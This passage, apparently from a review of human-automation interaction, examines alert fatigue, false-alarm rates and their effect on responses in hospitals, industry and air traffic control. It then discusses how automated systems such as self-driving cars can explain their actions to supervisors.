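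That advice is sensible, but the test assumes that fatigue spreads evenly across all alerts. The older definition quoted by Légat and colleagues applies to one type of alert at a time, and doctors describe something similar.

### What junior doctors describe

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors typically said they developed fatigue for specific types of alert. None said they were tired of all alerts, and none were entirely unaffected. Newton and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is a continuum, not something a person either has or lacks.

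They found that it occurred in three ways. Some doctors failed to notice an alert because alerts had become "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading further, which one compared to whack-a-mole. In other cases, doctors tried to read the alert but found it slow or confusing, and some eventually gave up and began to override such alerts quickly.

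Only the slow, confusing alerts consistently felt tiring to doctors. They often considered their shortcuts efficient and did not feel fatigued when using them, but these shortcuts could lead them to miss something important, especially when different alerts looked alike. A doctor who reports no fatigue may therefore be more likely to miss an alert than one who complains of it.

This is a problem for self-reported measures of fatigue, which also miss any alerts that doctors never noticed. Response times are no easier to interpret. A doctor who closes an alert within a second may have recognised it correctly or may not have read it, and one who spends 20 seconds on it may be thinking carefully or struggling with the wording. Newton and colleagues recommend combining computer data with doctors' own reports. Their interviews could not show how well the two agree, because the researchers did not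 observe the doctors at work or examine their responses to alerts.

Viewing alert fatigue as a continuum is compatible with Ray and colleagues' measure, since a fall in appropriate responses can be large or small. But the measure also requires the fall to be sustained, which is harder to reconcile with the interviews. One doctor said that fatigue came "in waves" during busy periods, and others described more of it on night shifts or at the end of a shift. A monthly average could hide these periods. If doctors recover afterwards, the waves are better described as overload, but patients can still be harmed during them.

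Some of the effects did last. Doctors who had made a mistake said they paid closer attention for a while, then went back to clicking through alerts. Others came to distrust alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones. Interviews like these can help explain a decline found in the computer records, and the records can show whether the shortcuts doctors consider safe really are.

### Overload or desensitisation?

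Ancker and colleagues tested these two explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinics' computer system showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted a smaller share of alerts. The researchers had over a million alerts, too many to judge individually, so as a proxy for uninformative alerts they counted repeats, which were alerts a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. If desensitisation was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less often the longer it had been in use.

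The results favoured the overload explanation, although clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower, which would be a drop from 20% to 14% for a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

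Only six new reminders had enough data to test for desensitisation. Just one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians were already receiving over 4,000 a year. If they had become desensitised to reminders in general, they might have responded poorly to a new one from the start, with no later decline. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors received alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation can evidently happen, even if it did not explain the overrides in these clinics.

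The evidence for overload also has other possible explanations. Suppose a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit. She accepts 33% of reminders when she gets three and 25% when she gets four, a drop of a quarter. Limited time would then account for most of the 30% difference, even if she had no trouble telling useful reminders from useless ones.

Repeated alerts could produce any of the four reasons for dismissing an alert. When a clinician had overridden a drug warning once, the chance of overriding it again for the same patient was 99.9%. That might be an automatic reaction, or the clinician may have made a sound decision the first time and seen no reason to change it. The study shows what makes clinicians accept fewer alerts, but not how much of that was alert fatigue, because nobody assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. Its suggestion to stop showing a clinician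 the same alert about the same patient makes sense whether the repeated overrides were automatic or considered.

### Limits on alarm rates in industry

Refineries and chemical plants have tried to set a limit on how many alarms a person should receive. A common guide is ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), last updated as *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). According to ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), the standard defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. By this definition, a message that an operator can correctly ignore should not be an alarm.

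Bill Hollifield, a member of the committee behind the standard, sets out the recommended rates for one operator. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, gives these figures:

| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| About 150 a day, or one every 10 minutes | Likely to be acceptable |
| About 300 a day, or two every 10 minutes | The maximum manageable |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood |

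An operator has to notice an alarm, investigate it, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. The time this takes varies greatly. If a pump has stopped, the operator can restart it, and could deal with several such alarms in 10 minutes. If a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full, the operator may have to compare six flows to find the cause, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

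The exact numbers have a fairly weak basis and are best treated as rules of thumb. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, by two other committee members, attributes the figure of 150 to unnamed studies and adds that many control rooms run at ten times that rate. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, however, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees and need more research to validate them.

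The industrial limits also concern overload more than alert fatigue. The clinicians in New York typically received about 5,000 alerts a year, or around 20 per working day, far below the industrial limit. Yet they overrode about four in five reminders and nearly all the drug warnings, so a low rate does not make people respond to alerts they consider useless. In intensive care, by contrast, 350 alarms a day from one bed would exceed the industrial maximum for an operator's post even if a nurse had no other patients.

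Daily averages can also hide periods when alarms arrive faster than anyone can handle them. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, comfortably within the target, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can handle at most 10 alarms every 10 minutes, the two floods exceeded that limit by 182 alarms.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one operator's console in the 12 hours before a fire killed two employees at the BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, was overflowing into a drum that should have held mostly gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but an operator did not radio colleagues about it until 6:17. In those seven minutes the console produced 55 alarms. The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms had distracted the operators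 and delayed their response. The operators were overloaded, but the delay does not show that they had stopped taking alarms seriously.

Even so, the console had met the standard's targets in most months of that year. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system be in flood for less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. Over 30 days, 1% is 7.2 hours, which could all fall within one operator's shift. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as a maximum peak rate. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA planned to do so and had given a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025.

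## Why false alarms weaken the response to true ones

A detector that sounds good can still produce mostly false alerts when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose that 1 case in every 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector produces an alert for 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of these set off an alert. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 5% of them, or 4,995, also set off an alert. Someone who checks all 5,090 alerts will find that only 95 of them, or about 1.9%, are true.

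To calculate this for any detector, let b be the base rate (the share of cases that are dangerous), h the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases that set off an alert) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that do). The positive predictive value is true alerts divided by all alerts:

PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

When danger is rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to 1, so false alarms outnumber true ones. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would increase the PPV only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to about 16%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would need to be just under 0.1%.

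The base rate matters just as much. If 1 case in 100 were dangerous, the original detector would have a PPV of 16%. A hospital can therefore make its alarms more informative by monitoring fewer healthy patients. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews at three Swedish emergency departments, in which many staff said that less experienced teams tended to put more patients on monitors without thinking about why.

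### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Signal detection theory describes the choice a designer faces in setting the threshold for an alert. A detector converts a measurement, such as heart rate, into a score. Dangerous cases tend to have higher scores than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Wherever the designer sets the threshold, some harmless cases will score above it (false alarms) and some dangerous ones below it (misses).

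Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average score for harmless events and the average score for dangerous ones, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires greater sensitivity.

If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.3. The designer could raise its threshold until the false-alarm rate was 0.5%, but the detector would then miss about 24 dangers in every 100 instead of 5, and its PPV would be about 13%. Keeping the 95% hit rate at that false-alarm rate would require a d′ of about 4.2, which means a better sensor or better software.

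Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, name the considerations that determine the best threshold: how probable the danger is, what errors cost and what correct responses are worth. If correct responses cost nothing, the standard rule is to give an alert when the score is at least β times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

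With 1 dangerous case in 1,000, the first part is 999. If a miss is also 999 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, where the example detector has it. A designer who thinks a miss is about a thousand times worse than a false alarm would therefore choose this detector, knowing that 98% of its alerts will be false. That ratio is not extreme if a miss could mean a death and a false alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time.

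This reasoning is weak because it assumes that the user acts on every alert. If the user acts on only half of the true alerts, the detector with a 95% hit rate leads to action in 47.5% of dangerous cases. A detector with a 76% hit rate whose user acts on 90% of true alerts would lead to action in about 68%. So the designer can't choose the best threshold without knowing how false alarms affect the user.

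### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance from reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. A nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bedside when it sounds, and relies on it by getting on with other work while it is silent.

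Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. The example detector's alerts are correct 1.9% of the time and its silence is correct 99.995% of the time, so an ideal user would be sceptical of its alerts but entirely at ease between them. For such a user, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

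Dixon and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a system failure. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. One group had no help, while the others had an automated aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. The researchers told these groups whether the aid was reliable and, if not, which kind of error it made.

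| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Average time to respond to a failure that the aid announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same kind of trial, no announcement) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses had no visible effect on compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded to its rare alerts as fast as those with a perfect aid, which was reasonable because these alerts were always true. False alarms slowed students so much that they responded later than students with no aid, though they still accepted 93% of the true alerts. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge before responding.

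False alarms also made users rely less on the aid when it was silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They evidently kept watching the gauge anyway, because their joystick control was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, even on trials with no alarms.

One possible reason is that 72 announcements interrupted these students, while 40 interrupted those with the perfect aid. Another is that a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas people may not notice a miss until later, if at all. Users who notice false alarms may conclude that the aid is generally bad, without considering which kind of error it makes. Dixon and colleagues also considered whether students were checking the gauge before alerts so they could decide faster when one came, but these students decided more slowly than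 anyone else.

The experiment suggests that a designer who lowers the alert threshold to avoid misses may lose some of the benefit, because users also stop trusting the aid when it gives no alert. The study was small, though, and failures were far more common than in most real supervision. More than half of the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms were true, a much higher share than for most hospital monitors.

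### When it is rational to ignore an alarm

The cry-wolf effect is more serious when people stop responding to some alarms than when they only respond slowly, because a slow response may still be in time. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

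Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching, and it usually gives worse results than a consistent choice. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes it as the extreme form of a general human tendency to spread choices around even when this reduces the total reward. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, both kinds of error are equally bad, and nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Someone who always responds is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% of alarms are true, someone who matches is again right 62.5% of the time, while someone who never responds is right 75%.

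In practice the two errors are seldom equally bad. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, c the cost of responding, and L the loss that a response would prevent if the alarm is true. Responding is worthwhile when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

When an alarm has a PPV of 1.9%, responding is worthwhile if the loss from ignoring a true alarm is more than about 54 times the burden of responding. If checking on a patient takes one minute, catching a real emergency must be worth more than 54 minutes of a nurse's time, which it plainly is. A reminder about a vaccine that the patient has probably had elsewhere might not meet this threshold.

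Conklin and colleagues discuss the technicians who monitor a submarine's computer network. Some of the alerts on their display come from the way the system was installed and will never clear. Conklin and colleagues argue that a technician who comes to regard the display as noise is drawing a rational conclusion from its history, but that the conclusion is catastrophic when a rare true alert arrives. The technician is right that the next alert is probably false, but whether he should ignore it also depends on how much damage an intrusion would do. It is sensible to ignore the particular alerts that never clear, but a mistake to extend the habit to the rest of the display.

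Responding to an alert also takes time the person could have spent on something else. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. These analysts have to ignore most alerts, so they need a good way to choose which ones to answer. An analyst who uses other evidence to choose a third of the alerts may catch most of the real attacks, while one who chooses a third at random would catch a third of them.

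If people matched probabilities with the 1.9% detector, they would act on about 2 of every 100 dangers. With the higher threshold, the detector would miss 24 dangers instead of 5, but people would act on about 10 because they would respond to more of its alerts. The exact numbers are speculative because they assume the students' behaviour would hold well below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested. Still, raising the threshold could lead people to act on more dangers even though the detector would miss more of them.

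### Habituation

Desensitisation can come from habituation, which is a decreased response to a repeated stimulus. According to the theory that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) use in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, the brain forms a memory of a stimulus when it first encounters it, then automatically compares later stimuli with that memory. If they match, the brain suppresses its response. This process doesn't depend on accuracy, so people can respond less even to a warning that is always right.

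Researchers at Brigham Young University studied habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. In an early study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as people saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity also fell, though less, for pictures of ordinary software. Those pictures don't warn of anything, so distrust can't explain that decline. The researchers concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

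Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that visual processing dropped dramatically by the second time people saw a warning, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. People habituated much less to warnings that changed their appearance than to conventional ones.

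Both studies took place in single laboratory sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. The varied warnings had an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. Participants' eyes paused at an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the five days, more slowly for the varied warnings.

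People who look less at a warning may still obey it, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked students to use their own phones to download and rate three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had been told to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, such as "Sell your web-browsing data", and had passed a quiz on these rules. They might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

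The 102 students who took part for long enough saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings varied rejected 76%. This decline is close to Ray and colleagues' proposed measure of alert fatigue, a fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline. It also occurred at an alert rate far below any industrial limit.

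Habituation was probably not the only cause. Only 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings (37%) listed a risky permission, so the students were also learning that most warnings required no action. Those who installed a risky app suffered no harm, which may have taught them that the rule did not matter. But these lessons were the same for both groups, and the only planned difference was how the warnings looked. Varying the appearance prevented 21 points of the 32-point fall, so much of the decline must have come from inattention. The remaining 11 points could have come from habituation to the varied warnings or a deliberate decision to stop heeding them.

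A break of a day or more also roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app. Designers who can hold back unimportant warnings can use this finding, but a nurse on a busy ward seldom gets a day without alarms.

### Nurses and air traffic controllers

Laboratory studies can show that the cry-wolf effect exists, but their participants are mostly students and their mistakes harm no one. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) looked for the effect in a children's hospital. The researchers put cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses' responses to monitors for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as "actionable" if it correctly reported the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care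 and 99.0% on the general ward were not actionable.

The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. These are the averages from their statistical model:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
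|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown came mostly from a minority of very late responses. The median response time was shorter after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but the time by which nurses had responded to 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes to almost 64.

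The slower responses fit the cry-wolf effect, but workload could explain them more simply. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be having a very busy shift, and the study was too small to adjust for this. "Potentially critical" refers to the type of alarm, not to whether the child was in danger, and nearly all of these alarms were non-actionable too. The study therefore shows slower responses to alarms in general, but not how quickly nurses would have reached a child in real trouble.

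The same group's larger study did adjust for other influences. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that, after the adjustment, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, but 1.2 minutes if the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. They were also faster if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention (5.5 minutes against 10.7), and if they were caring for one patient instead of more than two (3.5 against 10.6). The researchers suggested that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal something life-threatening.

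False alarms may still weaken responses, because nurses may have formed these judgements over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and the others in 8.8. Long exposure to useless alarms could explain the gap, but so could experienced nurses' greater skill at telling which alarms can wait. A two-hour count cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it would miss a decline in responsiveness that had levelled off long before.

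Johansson and colleagues also found that staff still respond quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms become more frequent. They analysed 396,011 alarms over two months in the Swedish emergency departments. Staff acknowledged severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and every 128 extra alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. The researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and staff may acknowledge an alarm without examining the patient.

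The clearest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar records of 495 such alerts in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower at those centres. A companion paper by the same team on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (also 2009), found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

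Accuracy probably explains part of the difference, since over half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with about 1% on the children's ward. But it can't explain all of it. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms were true, almost the same as for the controllers, and the students still slowed down.

The controllers were also watching the aircraft on radar, and often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. When an alert did come, they could quickly tell whether it was true. To check an alert, by contrast, the students had to work out the reading on an awkward gauge, and a nurse in the corridor has to walk to the room. Ignoring false alerts does little harm if people can easily recognise them by other means.

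This also limits what we can learn about alerts from the radar records. A controller who ignored alerts but watched the radar well would look much the same in those records as one who responded promptly to both. A delay of about a second, like the students', might not show up in an aircraft's path. The best test is a conflict that is hard to see on the radar, and the results for such conflicts are less reassuring. When the aircraft's paths made a conflict difficult to visualise, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. The researchers saw no need to substantially change how the system detects conflicts, but suggested modifying it to help with these cases.

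## What counts as an explanation

A nurse in a corridor or a pilot whose aircraft keeps climbing unexpectedly has no easy way to check what is happening, unlike an air traffic controller with a radar screen. The system could help by telling them what they would otherwise have to work out. Designers call this explanation, but they use the word for messages that have quite different purposes.

Suppose a car is driving itself at Level 3 when it enters fog, and it is about to hand control back. It could display "Take over now", which is an instruction and explains nothing. Here are seven explanations it could add, with made-up figures:

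| Question | Kind of explanation | Message to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system doing? | Current state | "Automated driving is on." |
| What set this off? | Trigger | "Thick fog." |
| Why does that matter? | Reason | "Sensor range is 60 metres, but stopping could take 100." |
| What will happen next? | Forecast | "Automated driving will end in 10 seconds." |
| How sure is the system? | Confidence | "80% likely to be fog, 20% a dirty camera." |
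| Which inputs weighed most? | Input weights | "Camera 70%, laser scanner 20%, humidity sensor 10%." |
| What would have changed the outcome? | Counterfactual | "With a sensor range of 100 metres, automated driving would have continued." |

A short statement of the trigger, or trigger cue, works here because the driver knows that fog is hard to see through and can supply the reason herself. "Lane model degraded" would be just as short but would not help her understand the problem. The forecast is the most useful message for the next 10 seconds because it gives her a deadline. The confidence message points her to the camera, which she can check. The counterfactual is little use at that moment, but she can learn a rule from it for the next foggy morning. She could probably do nothing with the input weights.

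People also ask why a system won't do something. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) imagine a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. Its operator might ask why it went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, and the software can answer from its records that there was an obstacle on the way to B. A safety inspector might ask why it can't go to Waypoint X. To answer, the software has to try out the instruction without moving the robot and report which rule blocked it, in this case because the waypoint is too close to a drum of waste. This kind of answer could have helped the drivers in Gothenburg who tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable.

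### When, and for whom

The car could give some of this information at other times. Before the journey, it could show that fog is likely on the route and that the driver will probably have to take over. After the journey, it could list the handover and its cause. An explanation at that point comes too late to help with the event itself, but it no longer competes for the driver's attention and can correct a false belief before the next event. For example, a message after landing could have shown the MD-88 captain that he had cancelled the altitude capture himself.

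*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) describes a proposal to choose between these times according to how attentive the person is. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail during an emergency, so that reading doesn't take up time people could use to avert the danger.

The designer who later repairs the system needs different information. If drivers complain that the car hands over on clear nights, she has to doubt the explanation "thick fog". She will want the camera images, the thresholds and the software version, which would not help a driver with 10 seconds to act. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that some programs for answering "why?" and "why not?" questions work through debugging features, so their answers may suit only software developers.

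Leue and colleagues define an explanation relative to its audience, as a piece of information that helps a representative R of a target group G understand a matter X, in a context C and with a goal θ. In the car example, X is the handover, R is a typical driver, C is a foggy road with 10 seconds to go, and θ is a safe takeover. If R is instead an engineer in a workshop, the same message may not count as an explanation.

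### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the system to act. It is plausible if it makes sense to the person who receives it. Suppose dirt on the camera makes a car hand control back to its driver, but the message comes from a separate program that checks the local weather, finds fog and displays "Thick fog". The driver can see fog through the windscreen, so she has no reason to doubt the message. She doesn't clean the camera, and the next day she relies on the car in sunshine, when the same fault can recur. A message such as "Contrast in image region 14 fell below 0.2" might be faithful but mean nothing to her.

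Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the cause it names. If they replay the drive in a simulator without the fog and the car still hands over control, the handover did not depend on the fog. A driver can't run that test, and her satisfaction with the message does not show that it is faithful. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* separates technical faithfulness, which includes whether an explanation is stable, from usefulness to people, which includes whether it helps them detect errors.

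Faithfulness is a particular problem in machine learning, where the explanation often comes from a second method that engineers apply to a finished model. According to *From Raw Signals to Understood States*, different methods can lead to materially different explanations of the same model's decisions. Someone who sees only one explanation cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one.

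Luckcuck and colleagues try to avoid the problem through the robot's design. The component that makes decisions also explains them, using a record of what it believed and which plan that belief triggered. This should make its explanation of a decision faithful, but only from the belief onwards. The robot may still use a neural network to recognise objects. If the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, "My sensors tell me there is an obstacle" would accurately explain why the robot turned, but not why the network made the mistake.

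Leue and colleagues want correctness to be part of the definition of an explanation. That seems right for supervisors, who need to predict what the machine will do, not just feel that they understand it. But under this definition, nobody can tell whether a message is an explanation just by reading it.

### Transparency and the bare mode label

It helps to distinguish transparency from explainability, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect its state and workings, and explainable to the extent that it can give a particular person information that helps them understand it. A carmaker that published all its software would make the car more transparent without explaining anything to most drivers. The 737 cockpit was a milder example, because it displayed the data but scattered it over several displays. Conversely, a sealed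 unit that correctly displays "Thick fog" explains a handover without letting anyone inspect its workings.

Not everyone uses "transparency" and "explainability" this way. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as a quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning, which is close to what others call explainability.

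A bare mode label, such as "ALT CAP" on the MD-88's display, is hard to classify. It counts as an explanation of the current state because it shows what the system is doing and designers put it there for pilots to act on. A pilot who knows the mode well can also predict from it that the aircraft will level off at the target altitude, but to a pilot who doesn't know the mode, it is only a name. Leue and colleagues' definition refers to a typical member of the group, so the label would qualify if a typical pilot understood it. That is doubtful for some modes, since nine of the Boeing 747 pilots looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

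Whether a label counts as an explanation affects what we can conclude from the evidence. If it does, explanation in general plainly doesn't prevent mode confusion, because most of the pilots who became confused in simulators had labels in front of them. Otherwise, explanation might still prevent mode confusion, but supporters of that claim have to specify what else a display must contain. It seems best to count the label as the most basic kind of explanation and ask what each further kind adds. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing present information alongside past values and future expectations. On the MD-88, "VERT SPD" could have changed to "VERT SPD, no altitude limit" as soon as the captain turned the wheel, which would have warned him of what was about to happen.

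### Two frameworks based on situation awareness

Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to set out what an "agent" (a robot or program that acts with some independence) should show its operator. The model's three levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one application, a robotic mule that carries soldiers' supplies. Its display can show the mule's location and current goal (level 1), the main reason for its present action, such as saving time (level 2), and its predicted resource use and arrival time (level 3).

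Unlike the levels of situation awareness, the levels of the SAT model don't build on one another. Chen and colleagues treat them as separate because an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They accept that more information gives the operator more to read, and would partly offset this by having the computer calculate the chances of success.

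Sanneman and Shah's SAFE-AI framework uses the same three levels but starts from the person's task. It also covers machine learning systems that classify but don't plan.

| What the supervisor must do | SAT: the agent shows | SAFE-AI: the system explains | Messages from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Its current state, goals, plans and proposed actions | What it did or is doing, including inputs and outputs | Current state |
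| Understand | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Why it did so, and what this means for its goals | Trigger, reason, input weights |
| Anticipate | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | What it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would change the outcome | Forecast, confidence, counterfactual |

The frameworks place goals at different levels. Chen and colleagues put them at level 1, as part of what the agent is currently doing, while Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2 because a goal can explain an action. SAFE-AI also adds counterfactuals to level 3.

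Some of the car's messages don't fit neatly. "Thick fog" reports something the car has detected, which would belong under perceiving, but it also gives the cause of the handover. The confidence message concerns what is there now (fog or dirt), although both frameworks associate uncertainty with the future. The same problem arises with the robotic mule's display, which put halos around the icons for things the mule had detected to show uncertainty that was surely about the present.

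Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis for deciding what a display should contain. The designer lists a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs at all three levels. The driver in the fog has to decide when to take the wheel and whether to slow down. She needs to know how long she has, how far ahead she can see, and whether the car will keep braking for obstacles until she takes over. None of the seven messages includes that last item, and she doesn't need the input weights for either decision.

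Sanneman and Shah would then test the explanations by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people about the items on the list. This checks whether the information reached people rather than whether they found it helpful. They add that good explanations support situation awareness but don't guarantee it, and that situation awareness doesn't guarantee good performance.

### Feature importance

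The input weights in the fog example are a feature-importance display, which is common in machine learning. Features are the inputs a model uses, or simplified versions of them that people can recognise. For images, a saliency map similarly highlights the parts that mattered most.

A well-known method, LIME, explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original:

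model's score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, and each w shows how strongly that feature pushes the score up or down in cases like this one. The formula approximates the model near a single case and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

Sanneman and Shah place these methods at level 2 because they help explain why the system made a particular decision. But "Camera 70%" leaves out the reason for the decision, which is that the car could not stop within the distance its sensors covered. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* cites a distinction by Holzinger and colleagues, who use "explainability" in a technical sense, for highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to a decision, and "causability" for how far an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding. A feature-importance display can provide explainability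 without causability.

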